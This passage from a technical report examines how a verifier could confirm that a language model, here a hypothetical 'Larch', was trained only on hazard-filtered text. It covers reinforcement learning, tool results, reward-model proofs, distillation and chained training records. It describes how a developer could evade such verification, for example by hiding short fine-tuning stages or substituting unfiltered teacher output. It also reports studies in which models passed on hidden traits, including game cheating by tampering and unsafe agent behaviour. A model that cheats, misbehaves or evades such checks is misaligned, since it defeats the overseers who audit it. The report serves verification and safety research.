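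Fine-tuning on clearly unrelated text therefore looks like a small risk when the claim concerns factual knowledge. The developer should still record this fine-tuning, since a verifier who doesn't know what the text was can't tell whether it was harmless.

### Why compute accounting would miss a short stage

Compute accounting compares the computing time that the developer's chips supplied with the time that the declared training stages required. It could reveal an undeclared second pretraining run if the verifier knows about all the chips, but a short fine-tuning stage uses far too little computing time to be detected this way.

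The accounting would have to be very precise to reveal a short undeclared stage. O'Brien and colleagues used 15,632 GPU-hours to train one of their models. At the same speed, training on another 305 million tokens would take about 9 GPU-hours. The average speed of their GPUs had a standard deviation of 0.3%, which corresponds to about 52 GPU-hours per model, so an undeclared stage of 9 GPU-hours would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

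Estimating the computation from the size of the model is even less precise. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual estimate of six, mainly because their software recalculated some values to save memory. A verifier using the usual estimate would have underestimated the computation in an honest run by 28%.

The developer could also avoid using extra computing time on the recorded machines by replacing some of the declared text in a recorded stage with hazardous text of the same length, or by renting a GPU elsewhere for less than $100. In the most extreme result, from Glarou and Jaggi, the text needed for recovery would fill about one-fortieth of a single pretraining step in *Deep Ignorance*.

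An attestation that stops at pretraining is weak evidence about a deployed model that may have gone through an undisclosed stage. The verifier can't ignore stages below some minimum size. Matching hashes from stage to stage is more useful than measuring computing time, because even one extra training step changes the weights. If the hashes have to match, a developer who trains on the filtered-out text would have to hide it inside a recorded stage or falsify a record.

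### What filtering still costs an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data is harder for an attacker to get than compute, so the small fine-tuning budgets don't show that filtering achieves little. They accept that fine-tuning takes little compute and that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more. But the creators of the biology collection used in the attack reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that assembling suitable training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

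Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, but this covers only the GPU time. They assume that the attacker already has the data. They also assume that the 305 million tokens are enough to restore the knowledge, which the original experiment didn't show. The assumption about data is reasonable for the protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public.

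Filtering can be a real obstacle for outsiders, especially compared with safeguards added later. It is a much smaller obstacle for a malicious developer, because anyone who runs a filter can keep what it removes. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* rejected about 35 million pretraining documents. Many were harmless, but a classifier could pick out the most relevant ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish their rejected documents, as a precaution.

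A developer may also have good reasons to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, such as medical or security researchers. They expect that a developer could add the missing content back fairly efficiently, without repeating all of pretraining, while an attacker would still find this expensive. Both models would then descend from the same attested run, and an attestation of that run couldn't show which one the public was using.

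Filtering offers better protection against mistakes. A careless developer who fine-tunes on customer-service conversations is unlikely to teach the model virology, but one who adds a large collection of scientific papers during mid-training might. Running the same filter over that collection takes little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, the GPU portion of applying the lenient filter to the mid-training data used about 0.02% as much computation as training the model.

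## Reinforcement learning, where the data is produced during training

A developer can run the pretraining filter over a mid-training collection because the collection exists before that stage begins. In reinforcement learning, much of the text doesn't exist until the model writes it during training, and tools such as a web browser add more as training runs.

### What goes into the stage

For a language model that uses tools, one round of reinforcement learning goes like this:

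1. The training program loads the current weights. In the first round, these are the final weights of the previous stage.
2. The program picks some tasks. Each has a prompt and often an environment, such as an isolated computer with files and tests on it.
3. The model attempts each task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. During an attempt, the model may run a command or open a web page. The result joins the text the model is working from.
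5. A program or a reward model scores each attempt. The program might test code that the model wrote. A reward model is another language model, trained to rate answers with a number.
6. The training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the next round starts from the new weights.

In GRPO, a common method, the last step compares attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the value

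Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. A positive value makes the attempt's tokens more likely and a negative value makes them less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from and the task has no effect.

| Input | Can a commitment fix it beforehand? | What the developer has to log |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Nothing more |
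| Prompts, environments, tests and answer keys | Yes | The tasks used in each round |
| Training code | Yes | Restarts and changes |
| Reward program or reward-model weights | Yes | Every score |
| The model's attempts | No | Their full text and the checkpoint that produced them |
| Tool results | Only if the tool uses a frozen collection | Every request and response |

A frozen collection is practical for some tasks. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, trained a model to search 29 million passages from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. A developer could filter and hash such a copy like any other training text. A live web page can change between visits, so only a log can show what the model received.

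### Why the pretraining defenses don't carry over

An attestation that a filter ran over the prompts doesn't cover the attempts or the tool results. The filter policy can still apply to them, but the training program has to check each text as it appears and drop any that fails before it affects the weights. The verifier needs evidence that this check ran throughout the stage.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the data-derived seed fails here too, because it needs the data in advance. They offer a variant for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch, provided each batch is too large for the developer to find a convenient order by trial and error. The variant looks like a poor fit for reinforcement learning. By the time the attempts exist, the developer already knows the weights they will change, which the seed was supposed to prevent. The developer could also generate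 several sets of attempts and keep the one that moves the weights in the direction it wants.

### Tasks about the filtered subject

The most direct way to bring back filtered knowledge is to reward the model for it. How well this works probably depends on whether the model can succeed by luck. Suppose Larch knows no virology and makes 16 attempts at a question with four options. It has a 99% chance of guessing right at least once, so nearly every question produces correct answers to reinforce, and training gradually teaches the model the answer key. But it is practically impossible for Larch to write out a full laboratory procedure by luck. It would have to find the procedure with a tool or already know most of it.

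The closest experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the open model gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology. Its developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then gave the model a web browser and trained it with reinforcement learning on biology questions, deliberately flawed laboratory protocols, and requests it would normally refuse.

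The retrained model scored substantially higher on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the model to be below the "High" capability level for biological and chemical risk.

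These results don't show how much filtered knowledge came back, because Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison. They instead compared it with o4-mini, whose developers hadn't reduced the biology data in the same way, and found no clear sign that the reduction had lowered gpt-oss's biology scores. So there may have been little missing knowledge to restore.

No study has measured how much reinforcement learning it takes to recover filtered knowledge. The recovery budgets reported by O'Brien and colleagues and by Glarou and Jaggi come from fine-tuning on existing text, so a verifier can't assume they apply to reinforcement learning. Running the same reinforcement learning tasks on the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models would be a good first test.

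### Web pages and other tool results

Training programs normally exclude tool results from the loss with a loss mask, a list that marks each token 1 if it counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. The model can still use a retrieved page, but training doesn't directly teach it to reproduce the page. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the mask gave better and more stable results. An honest developer therefore has a practical reason to use one.

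The mask seems to block most direct learning. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted the output of computer commands before and after training. Ordinary GRPO, which masks this output, barely changed their predictions. Command output is very different from a virology paper, though, so this is only indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge.

Retrieved text can still reach the weights through the model's own words. If Larch copies a step from a web page into a successful answer, training makes those copied tokens more likely. *R-Search* (2025) describes a method that deliberately uses this effect, masking the retrieved documents but training on the evidence that the model writes from them. Song and colleagues also mask the documents, but they have a separate model write new solutions based on them and train the main model to memorize those solutions.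 Their stated aim is to turn retrieved information into internal knowledge.

Some developers also remove the mask on purpose. Shrivastava and colleagues use the loss

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_Env

where L_Env measures how badly the model predicts the output of its commands, and λ is 0.05. That output can include the contents of files and responses from websites. The change needs no extra attempts, and even failed ones now teach the model something. It raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on a test of computer tasks from 2.70% to 5.17%. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes a similar change during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning starts.

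If Larch's developer trained this way with a live browser, any hazardous page that Larch opened would become training text. The training record has to include the mask as well as the pages, because the same log of attempts could come from a run in which the model learned almost nothing from the pages or from one that trained it on every word.

The mask can also be wrong by accident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that this happens easily and recommends automatically checking that the mask has the same length as the text, contains only zeros and ones, and isn't all zeros. A mask of all ones would pass these checks but let in every web page. For a filtering claim, the program also has to check that each token from a tool has a zero.

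Rules for tool access can reduce reliance on the mask. The developer could route every request through one program that applies the filter policy, blocks pages that fail, and logs the rest. The environments must have no other network connection.

### Checking the tasks and the attempts

Before training, the developer should commit to the whole task set, including the environments, tests and answer keys. The record should also name any other models that helped make the tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, kept only tasks that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so GPT-5 influenced their training data without writing any of the answers used in training.

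An auditor can partly check whether the task list is complete. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's behavior on a prompt before and after the stage, looking at whether it succeeds more often and how far its answers have shifted. Given two mathematics prompts, only one of them from training, their method picked out the training prompt about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked less well on prompts that the model could already solve. A filtered model would presumably fail many hazardous tasks at first, which should make them easier to detect. However, the auditor needs the weights from before and after the stage and has to guess which prompts to test.

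The logged attempts need checking because the developer could replace them with text from an unfiltered model. Projects that train on strangers' computers face a similar problem. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Volunteers' machines generated the attempts, and trusted machines checked them and updated the weights. The project used several checks:

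- Each volunteer's machine hashed the weights it downloaded and compared the result with the trainer's SHA-256 value.
- A seed determined which tasks each machine received, so volunteers couldn't choose easy ones.
- The machine stored a short fingerprint of the model's internal values after every 32 tokens. A trusted machine ran the finished text through the same weights and compared the values. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.
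- The trusted machine also checked whether the tokens looked like random choices from the model's own probabilities, and whether the attempt had ended naturally.

The fingerprint method comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that the method can't detect when a model that is cheaper to run writes the text and the declared model only processes it afterwards. The check on token probabilities is meant to close this gap. It should catch a much weaker model, but an unfiltered sibling of Larch would choose similar words in most sentences. Only a few tokens containing hazardous facts might look unlikely, and the check could well miss them.

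Ong and colleagues also warn that the method has trouble detecting slight training updates. Reinforcement learning consists of slight updates, so a fingerprint may not show whether an attempt came from the recorded checkpoint or from one that had undergone a little undeclared training. Hashes therefore have to identify the exact checkpoint for each round.

Storing all those checkpoints is more practical if only the changes between them are saved. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of weights in 16-bit format stay the same from one step to the next, because most updates are too small to change the rounded value. Storing only the compressed changes took about one seventy-ninth of the space of the full weights. At that rate, 500 rounds of Larch would need about 90 gigabytes instead of 7 terabytes. These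 16-bit copies are enough to check attempts, but replaying an update also requires the more precise weights and the optimizer state.

*INTELLECT-2* assumes that only the trainer can be trusted, not the volunteers. For a filtering claim, the trainer can't be trusted either, because it is the developer, who has the motive to cheat. An outside party would have to check the attempts, and the verifier would also need evidence that each update used them. Liu and Sharma's system might provide that evidence, because it commits to each batch when it is used and doesn't require the data to exist in advance. For reinforcement learning, the batch would have to include the attempts, scores and mask.

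### Proving where a reward came from

A reward model trained on unfiltered text can also bring back filtered knowledge. It returns only a number, not text, but if it gives correct statements about virology higher scores, Larch can learn which of its guesses were right. Nobody has measured how much knowledge a model gains this way. The gain should be smallest for long procedures that Larch would never produce by chance.

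The verifier therefore needs to know which reward model produced the scores and what it was trained on. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, address the question of which model it was, using a mathematical proof for each score:

1. The operator of the reward model registers a commitment to its weights, along with the rounding rules and the software for checking proofs.
2. Each request gets an identifier computed from hashes of the prompt and answer, a random value and other details. This prevents the operator from reusing a proof for another request.
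3. The operator runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and proves that each operation was correct.
4. Further proofs show that the weights used in those operations match the commitment.
5. An auditor checks the complete package without seeing the full weights or running the model.

The link to the weights matters because a proof of the arithmetic alone would be equally valid for another model. When Liao and colleagues tested a generic proof without these links, it remained valid after they substituted a different model commitment. In their main tests, their own system rejected all 13 kinds of tampering at each of three combinations of model size and text length.

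On one A100 GPU, producing a complete proof took 49.8 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter reward model with 256 tokens, and 206.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model with 512 tokens. Linking the calculation to the committed weights took about three-quarters of the time in both cases. Auditors needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check each proof.

If Larch's reinforcement learning has 500 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per round, it produces 128,000 scores. At 206.1 seconds each, proving all of them would take one GPU about 305 days. Proving a random 1% would take about three days but could miss a small number of false scores. Real attempts may also be much longer. Liao and colleagues tested up to 1,024 tokens, whereas attempts in *ECHO* could fill about 16,000 tokens.

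Rounding changes the scores somewhat. The provable version and the original reward model ranked the two answers the same way in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts. A developer could avoid any mismatch by training on the provable version's scores.

The proof also starts after the text is converted into numbers, so it doesn't show that the scored numbers came from the logged answer. Without a separate check of that step, a developer could log one answer and prove the score of another.

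Liao and colleagues don't certify the reward model's training. To support a filtering claim, the reward model needs its own training record, covering its starting weights, the rated answers it learned from and the filter policy applied to them. Reward models usually start from an existing language model. If that model learned from unfiltered text, the text could influence the model being trained through the reward scores, even with a perfect proof of every score. A program that compares answers with a fixed key is much easier to check, because the verifier can inspect the key and rerun the program.

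## Distillation and synthetic data from unfiltered models

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate text or probabilities supplied by another (the teacher). The teacher can pass on far more information than a reward model, which gives only a score for each attempt. The teacher may have learned from unfiltered text, and it may belong to a company that discloses nothing about its training.

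### Learning from a teacher's text or its probabilities

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the program running the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A student model can learn from the finished text or from the probabilities.

In text distillation, the teacher answers prompts and the student trains on the answers like any other text. The loss is

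L_text = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | sₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the text before it, p_S is the student's probability and N is the number of tokens. In probability distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities p_T for every token v in the vocabulary:

L_prob = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | sₜ) · log(p_T(v | sₜ) ÷ p_S(v | sₜ))

For the last word of "the capital of Australia is Canberra", text distillation gives the student only "Canberra". Probability distillation also gives it the probabilities the teacher assigned to "Sydney", "Melbourne" and every other option. Developers often keep only the most likely tokens at each position to save storage.

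The teacher doesn't have to write the training text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used a version of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities, so a text filter would examine only the student's own writing.

Synthetic data is text that a model wrote from scratch or rewrote from existing documents. Training on it is text distillation, even if the developer doesn't call it that. When a model rewrites a harmless document that the filter approved, it may add details from its own training.

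The teacher is therefore part of the student's lineage. If the teacher trained on virology papers, those papers changed its weights, its weights determine its answers, and the answers change the student's weights. This happens even though the developer copies no weights, and the two models can differ in size and architecture. The hash of a synthetic dataset identifies the text but not the model that wrote it, so a training record has to name the teacher separately.

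Developers may filter model-written text for reasons other than safety. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write tasks and worked solutions for training models to use a command line. The filters it describes remove overlap with the test set, responses containing Chinese characters, and "identity leaks", presumably passages in which the teacher model gives its own name. These filters would improve the student model but wouldn't remove hazardous knowledge, and removing identity leaks also removes a clue to the text's origin.

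### Knowledge that a text filter misses

A filter designed for web pages and papers may work less well on a teacher model's answers, because a short answer may not contain the two listed terms that the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* needs to flag it. Training on answers that look harmless can also raise a model's hazardous capability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports this effect in open models trained on a stronger model's scientific answers.

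A teacher model's probabilities can give a student model facts that appear nowhere in the student's training text. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had GPT-2, a small language model, memorize 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. They then trained students on GPT-2's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. A student trained on 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 65.2% of the others, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and a student trained on 20% got 21.3% right. Because the labels were random, the students couldn't have worked out the missing ones from a general rule.

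In smaller networks, deleting the lowest probabilities weakened the effect, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only the most likely tokens may block it. The student models were also trained on sequences of exactly the same kind as the missing ones, which made the missing ones far easier to learn than virology would be from probabilities on general text.

In a later experiment, keeping only the top tokens did not fully block the transfer of what the teacher had learned. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 examples to teach a model to predict the output of a random mathematical function. This teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. They removed every text containing digits or words from the original task, and trained a student on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, minus any that the filter would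 have removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained on the text alone explained none of it, although it learned to answer in the right format. Two other random functions gave weaker results.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of factual knowledge in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teacher models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had the teachers write 3,000 sequences of numbers, and trained student models on those sequences. The students' GPQA scores rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points, which would be alarming if the students had learned the answers from the numbers.

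A control experiment makes this much less convincing. One student rose from 26.3% to 29.8%, but it also reached 28.3% when its teacher had never trained on GPQA, a difference of only three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the same student gained 6.3 points with the trained teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 with the other teacher's. That gap is harder to dismiss, but the trained teacher had seen only ARC's training questions, so it may have passed on skill at this type of test rather than facts. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

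None of these experiments tested hazardous facts. They give a verifier good reason to distrust probabilities from an unfiltered teacher, but only weak evidence that a student model can learn the teacher's facts from unrelated text.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from text that appears unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they prompted the teacher to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. Students also acquired the teacher's traits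 when the training data was computer code the teacher had written.

Student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that gave malicious answers became more likely to give such answers themselves, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Merve Hickok, a policy researcher, suspects in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filter left some meaningful references in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers identifies the ones linked to a trait no better than chance.

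Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this (summarized in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). If the student starts from the same weights the teacher started from, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The theorem covers only a single step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait survives a whole training run.

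Later studies found that harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues adjusted a teacher model's internal numerical values so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a 34.3-point increase in unsafe behavior after training on filtered records of an agent's work, though results varied widely between runs.

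Probabilities generally carry more than text does, as these comparisons show:

| What the teacher had learned | Student trained on text | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A random function (Dubiński and colleagues) | Explained 0% of the variation | 38% |
| To answer in French when the prompt contains a female name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Up to 17.0% of such prompts, after 4.5 million number sequences | 23.5%, after 90,000 sequences |
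| To refuse when the prompt contains a trigger (Mansurov and colleagues) | 1.7%, no more than before training | 20.5% on average, 85.5% at most |
| GPQA questions, passed on through numbers (Mansurov and colleagues) | Gained 3.2 points | Gained 1.9 points |

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that text partly hides the teacher's trait because it records only one random choice at each position. In their simplified setup, where the student could learn only one adjustment to its internal values, a few hundred examples with full probabilities recovered the teacher's adjustment almost exactly, while tens of thousands of text examples still fell well short. A training record should therefore specify whether the developer distilled from text or from full probabilities.

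### Do teacher and student need a common start?

If subliminal learning required a common starting point, a developer could avoid it by choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family. Two 2026 studies disagree about whether a common starting point is necessary, but they tested different things.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's internal values in one direction. They extracted the vector that a prompt such as "You love cats" produces in the teacher. The numbers the teacher wrote no longer passed on the preference when this vector was removed during writing, but they did when the vector was added without any prompt. Training also gave students a vector pointing in a similar direction.

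To explain why transfer fails between different models, Blank and colleagues took vectors for ten traits from a Qwen model and an OLMo model. They tested whether adding a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text the other model wrote under that trait. The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text but helped much less with the other's, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This suggests that the two models represent the same trait differently. However, the researchers did not train any student on another model's output, so the test can't establish that such a student would learn nothing.

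Tang and colleagues did train such students, using mostly small models whose starting weights, data order, training text and architecture they could vary. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. These are some of their results for training on number sequences:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
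|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students passed this test than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. The effect is much larger with one, though, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general ability.

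When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, the advantage of a common starting point largely disappeared. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the probabilities included those for the word "bear" itself, so the signal was not entirely hidden. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer within one model fell sharply, and transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a larger one almost disappeared.

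Other evidence is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter-counting skill passed between copies of a Qwen model but not from the Qwen model to a Nemotron model. But *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed model families through ordinary language and survived a filter based on meaning. Using an unrelated teacher probably reduces the risk for text distillation, but a verifier can't treat it as proof that nothing passed.

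For a filtering claim, it matters more that these studies mostly concern preferences and dispositions. A steering vector can make a model talk about owls because the model already knows what owls are. A properly filtered student doesn't know the hazardous laboratory procedures, so a vector can't bring them out. If Blank and colleagues are right about the mechanism, hazardous facts are therefore unlikely to pass through unrelated text. They might still pass through probabilities, since the random-function experiment shows that something new can be transmitted that way.

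### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

Distillation can also help remove knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous subject. They applied unlearning until the model performed badly in Korean, then trained a student from random weights to match the unlearned model's probabilities.

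The student kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. Experiments that kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division gave similar results, although one unlearning method worked less well there.

The random start was essential. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had only seen English, the two gave almost identical outputs, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly. A verifier who accepts distillation as a way to remove knowledge therefore needs evidence of the student's starting weights as well as its outputs.

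Starting from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

W_damaged = (1 − α) · W_unlearned + α · β · noise

Here α controls how much of the old weights to replace, and β controls the strength of the random noise. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% as much computation. It also made Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) more resistant to relearning answers about biological and cyber weapons. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, perhaps because the distillation used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

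Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge in the teacher before distillation and did not filter its output, so their results don't show that filtering a teacher's answers is enough. In the language experiment, the training text was an unlabeled mixture that still included Korean, but the teacher no longer supplied useful probabilities for it. A developer who used this method for a hazardous subject might end up with a safe model, but couldn't claim that hazardous text was absent from its training. The developer would have to make a claim about unlearning and distillation instead, and support it with tests of how quickly the knowledge returns.

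### A closed teacher from another company

Suppose Larch's developer fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens of answers from a teacher model that another company offers only through an API. The verifier could require a filtered teacher, ask the developer to filter and commit to the teacher's answers, or accept the teacher as an unattested input.

Requiring a filtered teacher would give the strongest assurance, but Larch's developer can't show on its own that the teacher was filtered. The teacher's developer would have to supply records for every stage of the teacher's training, and the same for any models the teacher was itself trained on, along with evidence that the weights from that training produced the answers. It has little reason to do this for a customer, let alone a competitor. In practice, the requirement would force Larch's developer to use another teacher.

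An open teacher model would make the evidence easier to collect, but that evidence might not be enough. For gpt-oss-120b, one of the K2 models' teachers, a verifier has only OpenAI's word that it filtered the pretraining data. A developer with enough computing power could instead train its own larger teacher on the filtered collection and attest both runs.

Larch's developer can filter the teacher's answers even when the teacher is closed, because it has the text. It can run the committed filter policy over every prompt and answer, hash what remains, and prove that fine-tuning used only the hashed text. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a false statement about the teacher's identity wouldn't let openly hazardous answers through. The filter should also examine related answers together, since a hazardous procedure could be spread over several.

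If the API also returns probabilities, the developer should either leave them out of training or commit to them too. Storing 32 probabilities with their token numbers takes roughly 200 bytes per token, or about 40 gigabytes for 200 million tokens. A program could delete the probabilities of hazardous terms, but experiments by Dubiński, Tang and their colleagues show that this kind of deletion doesn't stop all transfer. Training on text alone is safer and easier to verify.

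Methods for finding hidden traits would add little here. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a program that searches for the prompt that best explains a dataset. Given number sequences from a teacher with a favorite animal, it identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change common to all the copies. Hu and colleagues ran their main tests with the teacher's own base model, and Egan and colleagues' method assumes that teacher and student share one. But nobody outside the company has a closed teacher's weights. Both methods also look for dispositions rather than missing facts. Questioning the teacher directly wouldn't settle the matter either, because it may withhold information.

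The developer's remaining choice is to report the teacher as an unattested input. The developer would record the teacher's company, the model version and the dates, along with how many tokens the teacher generated, on which subjects, and whether the student was also trained on its output probabilities. The record should also include whether the two models share a base, as far as the developer knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the risk of deliberately planted behavior is higher when the teacher is an outside model with opaque training data, so the verifier should review this entry carefully.

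For Larch, the most defensible arrangement combines filtering with disclosure. Its developer could then claim that all the training text passed the filter and that one model with unknown training data wrote 200 million tokens of it, but not that only filtered data influenced the weights. A verifier might reasonably accept this if the answers were about customer service. If the closed model had instead rewritten a large collection of biology papers for mid-training, the verifier should insist on a different teacher or treat the filtering claim as unproved.

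## Chaining records across the whole lineage

Evidence for a single stage covers only the step from that stage's inputs to its output. To check a claim about the released weights, a verifier has to link the evidence for every stage, from the released file back to the untrained initial weights.

### What each record has to contain

For a filtering claim, the training record of stage i needs six entries:

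Rᵢ = (Mᵢ, Dᵢ, Fᵢ, Cᵢ, oᵢ, Eᵢ)

- Mᵢ lists the hashes of all the weights that went into the stage and the role of each: starting weights, teacher or reward model.
- Dᵢ is a commitment to every dataset.
- Fᵢ is the hash of the filter policy, with evidence that the data passed it.
- Cᵢ identifies the code and settings.
- oᵢ is the hash of the weights that came out.
- Eᵢ is the evidence that running Cᵢ on Mᵢ and Dᵢ produced oᵢ.

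Conversions and averages need records too, even if they use no data.

Two records join when a hash in one record's list of models matches the other record's output hash. Joining all the records gives a graph with an arrow from each set of weights to the weights it helped produce. The graph branches wherever a stage used more than one model.

Each record should also contain the hashes of the earlier records it builds on. Otherwise, a developer could write two records for the same weights, one that lists a folder of virology papers and one that doesn't, and later show whichever was more convenient.

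The filter's report and the training record also have to identify the data in the same way. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware attestation for pretraining, fine-tuning and conversion to lower precision, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. When a dataset is too large for protected memory, the system hashes each document as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The combined value won't equal the root of a Merkle tree over the same documents, so if the filter's report contains only the Merkle root, the verifier can't tell whether the two datasets match.

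### How a verifier follows the chain

1. Hash the released file and find the record with this output hash.
2. Check the record's signature and date, then the evidence that the listed inputs produced the output.
3. For each dataset, check that the record names the agreed filter policy and that the evidence of filtering covers this exact commitment. For text that arises during training, check that the filter ran within the stage.
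4. For each model in the record, find the record with that model's hash as its output, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
5. Where a record declares a fresh random start, recompute the starting weights from the seed and compare the hashes. This path is then finished.
6. Accept the chain once every path has ended at a random start. Reject it if a model has no record, a dataset has no evidence of filtering, or any other check fails.

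Following the hashes takes little time, since even a complicated model would probably have hundreds of records at most. Checking the evidence for each stage takes much longer.

Rejecting a chain over one missing record may seem harsh, but a developer who trained on hazardous text would leave out exactly that record.

### Why an unbroken chain would be enough

A set of weights is clean if every text that influenced it, directly or through another model, passed the filter policy. Fresh random weights are clean because no text has influenced them. If a stage uses only clean models and trains only on text that passed the filter, the weights it produces are also clean. So if every stage from the random weights to the release meets these conditions, the released weights are clean.

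The argument has five premises:

1. No two different files in the chain have the same hash.
2. The evidence for each stage is sound.
3. Each record lists all the inputs to its stage.
4. The weights at the start of every path are untrained.
5. The listed inputs include teachers and reward models as well as starting weights.

The verifier doesn't need to know about everything else the developer has trained. If the developer has an unfiltered sibling of Larch in another data center, that model can affect the released weights only by contributing to a recorded stage. By the third premise, the record would then list the model or the data it generated.

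"Clean" means only that the text passed the filter. If the filter misses hazardous documents, the final model can still be hazardous even when every record in the chain is complete and correct.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about hashes is the safest, because with SHA-256 a developer would have to try about 2¹²⁸ files to find two with the same hash.

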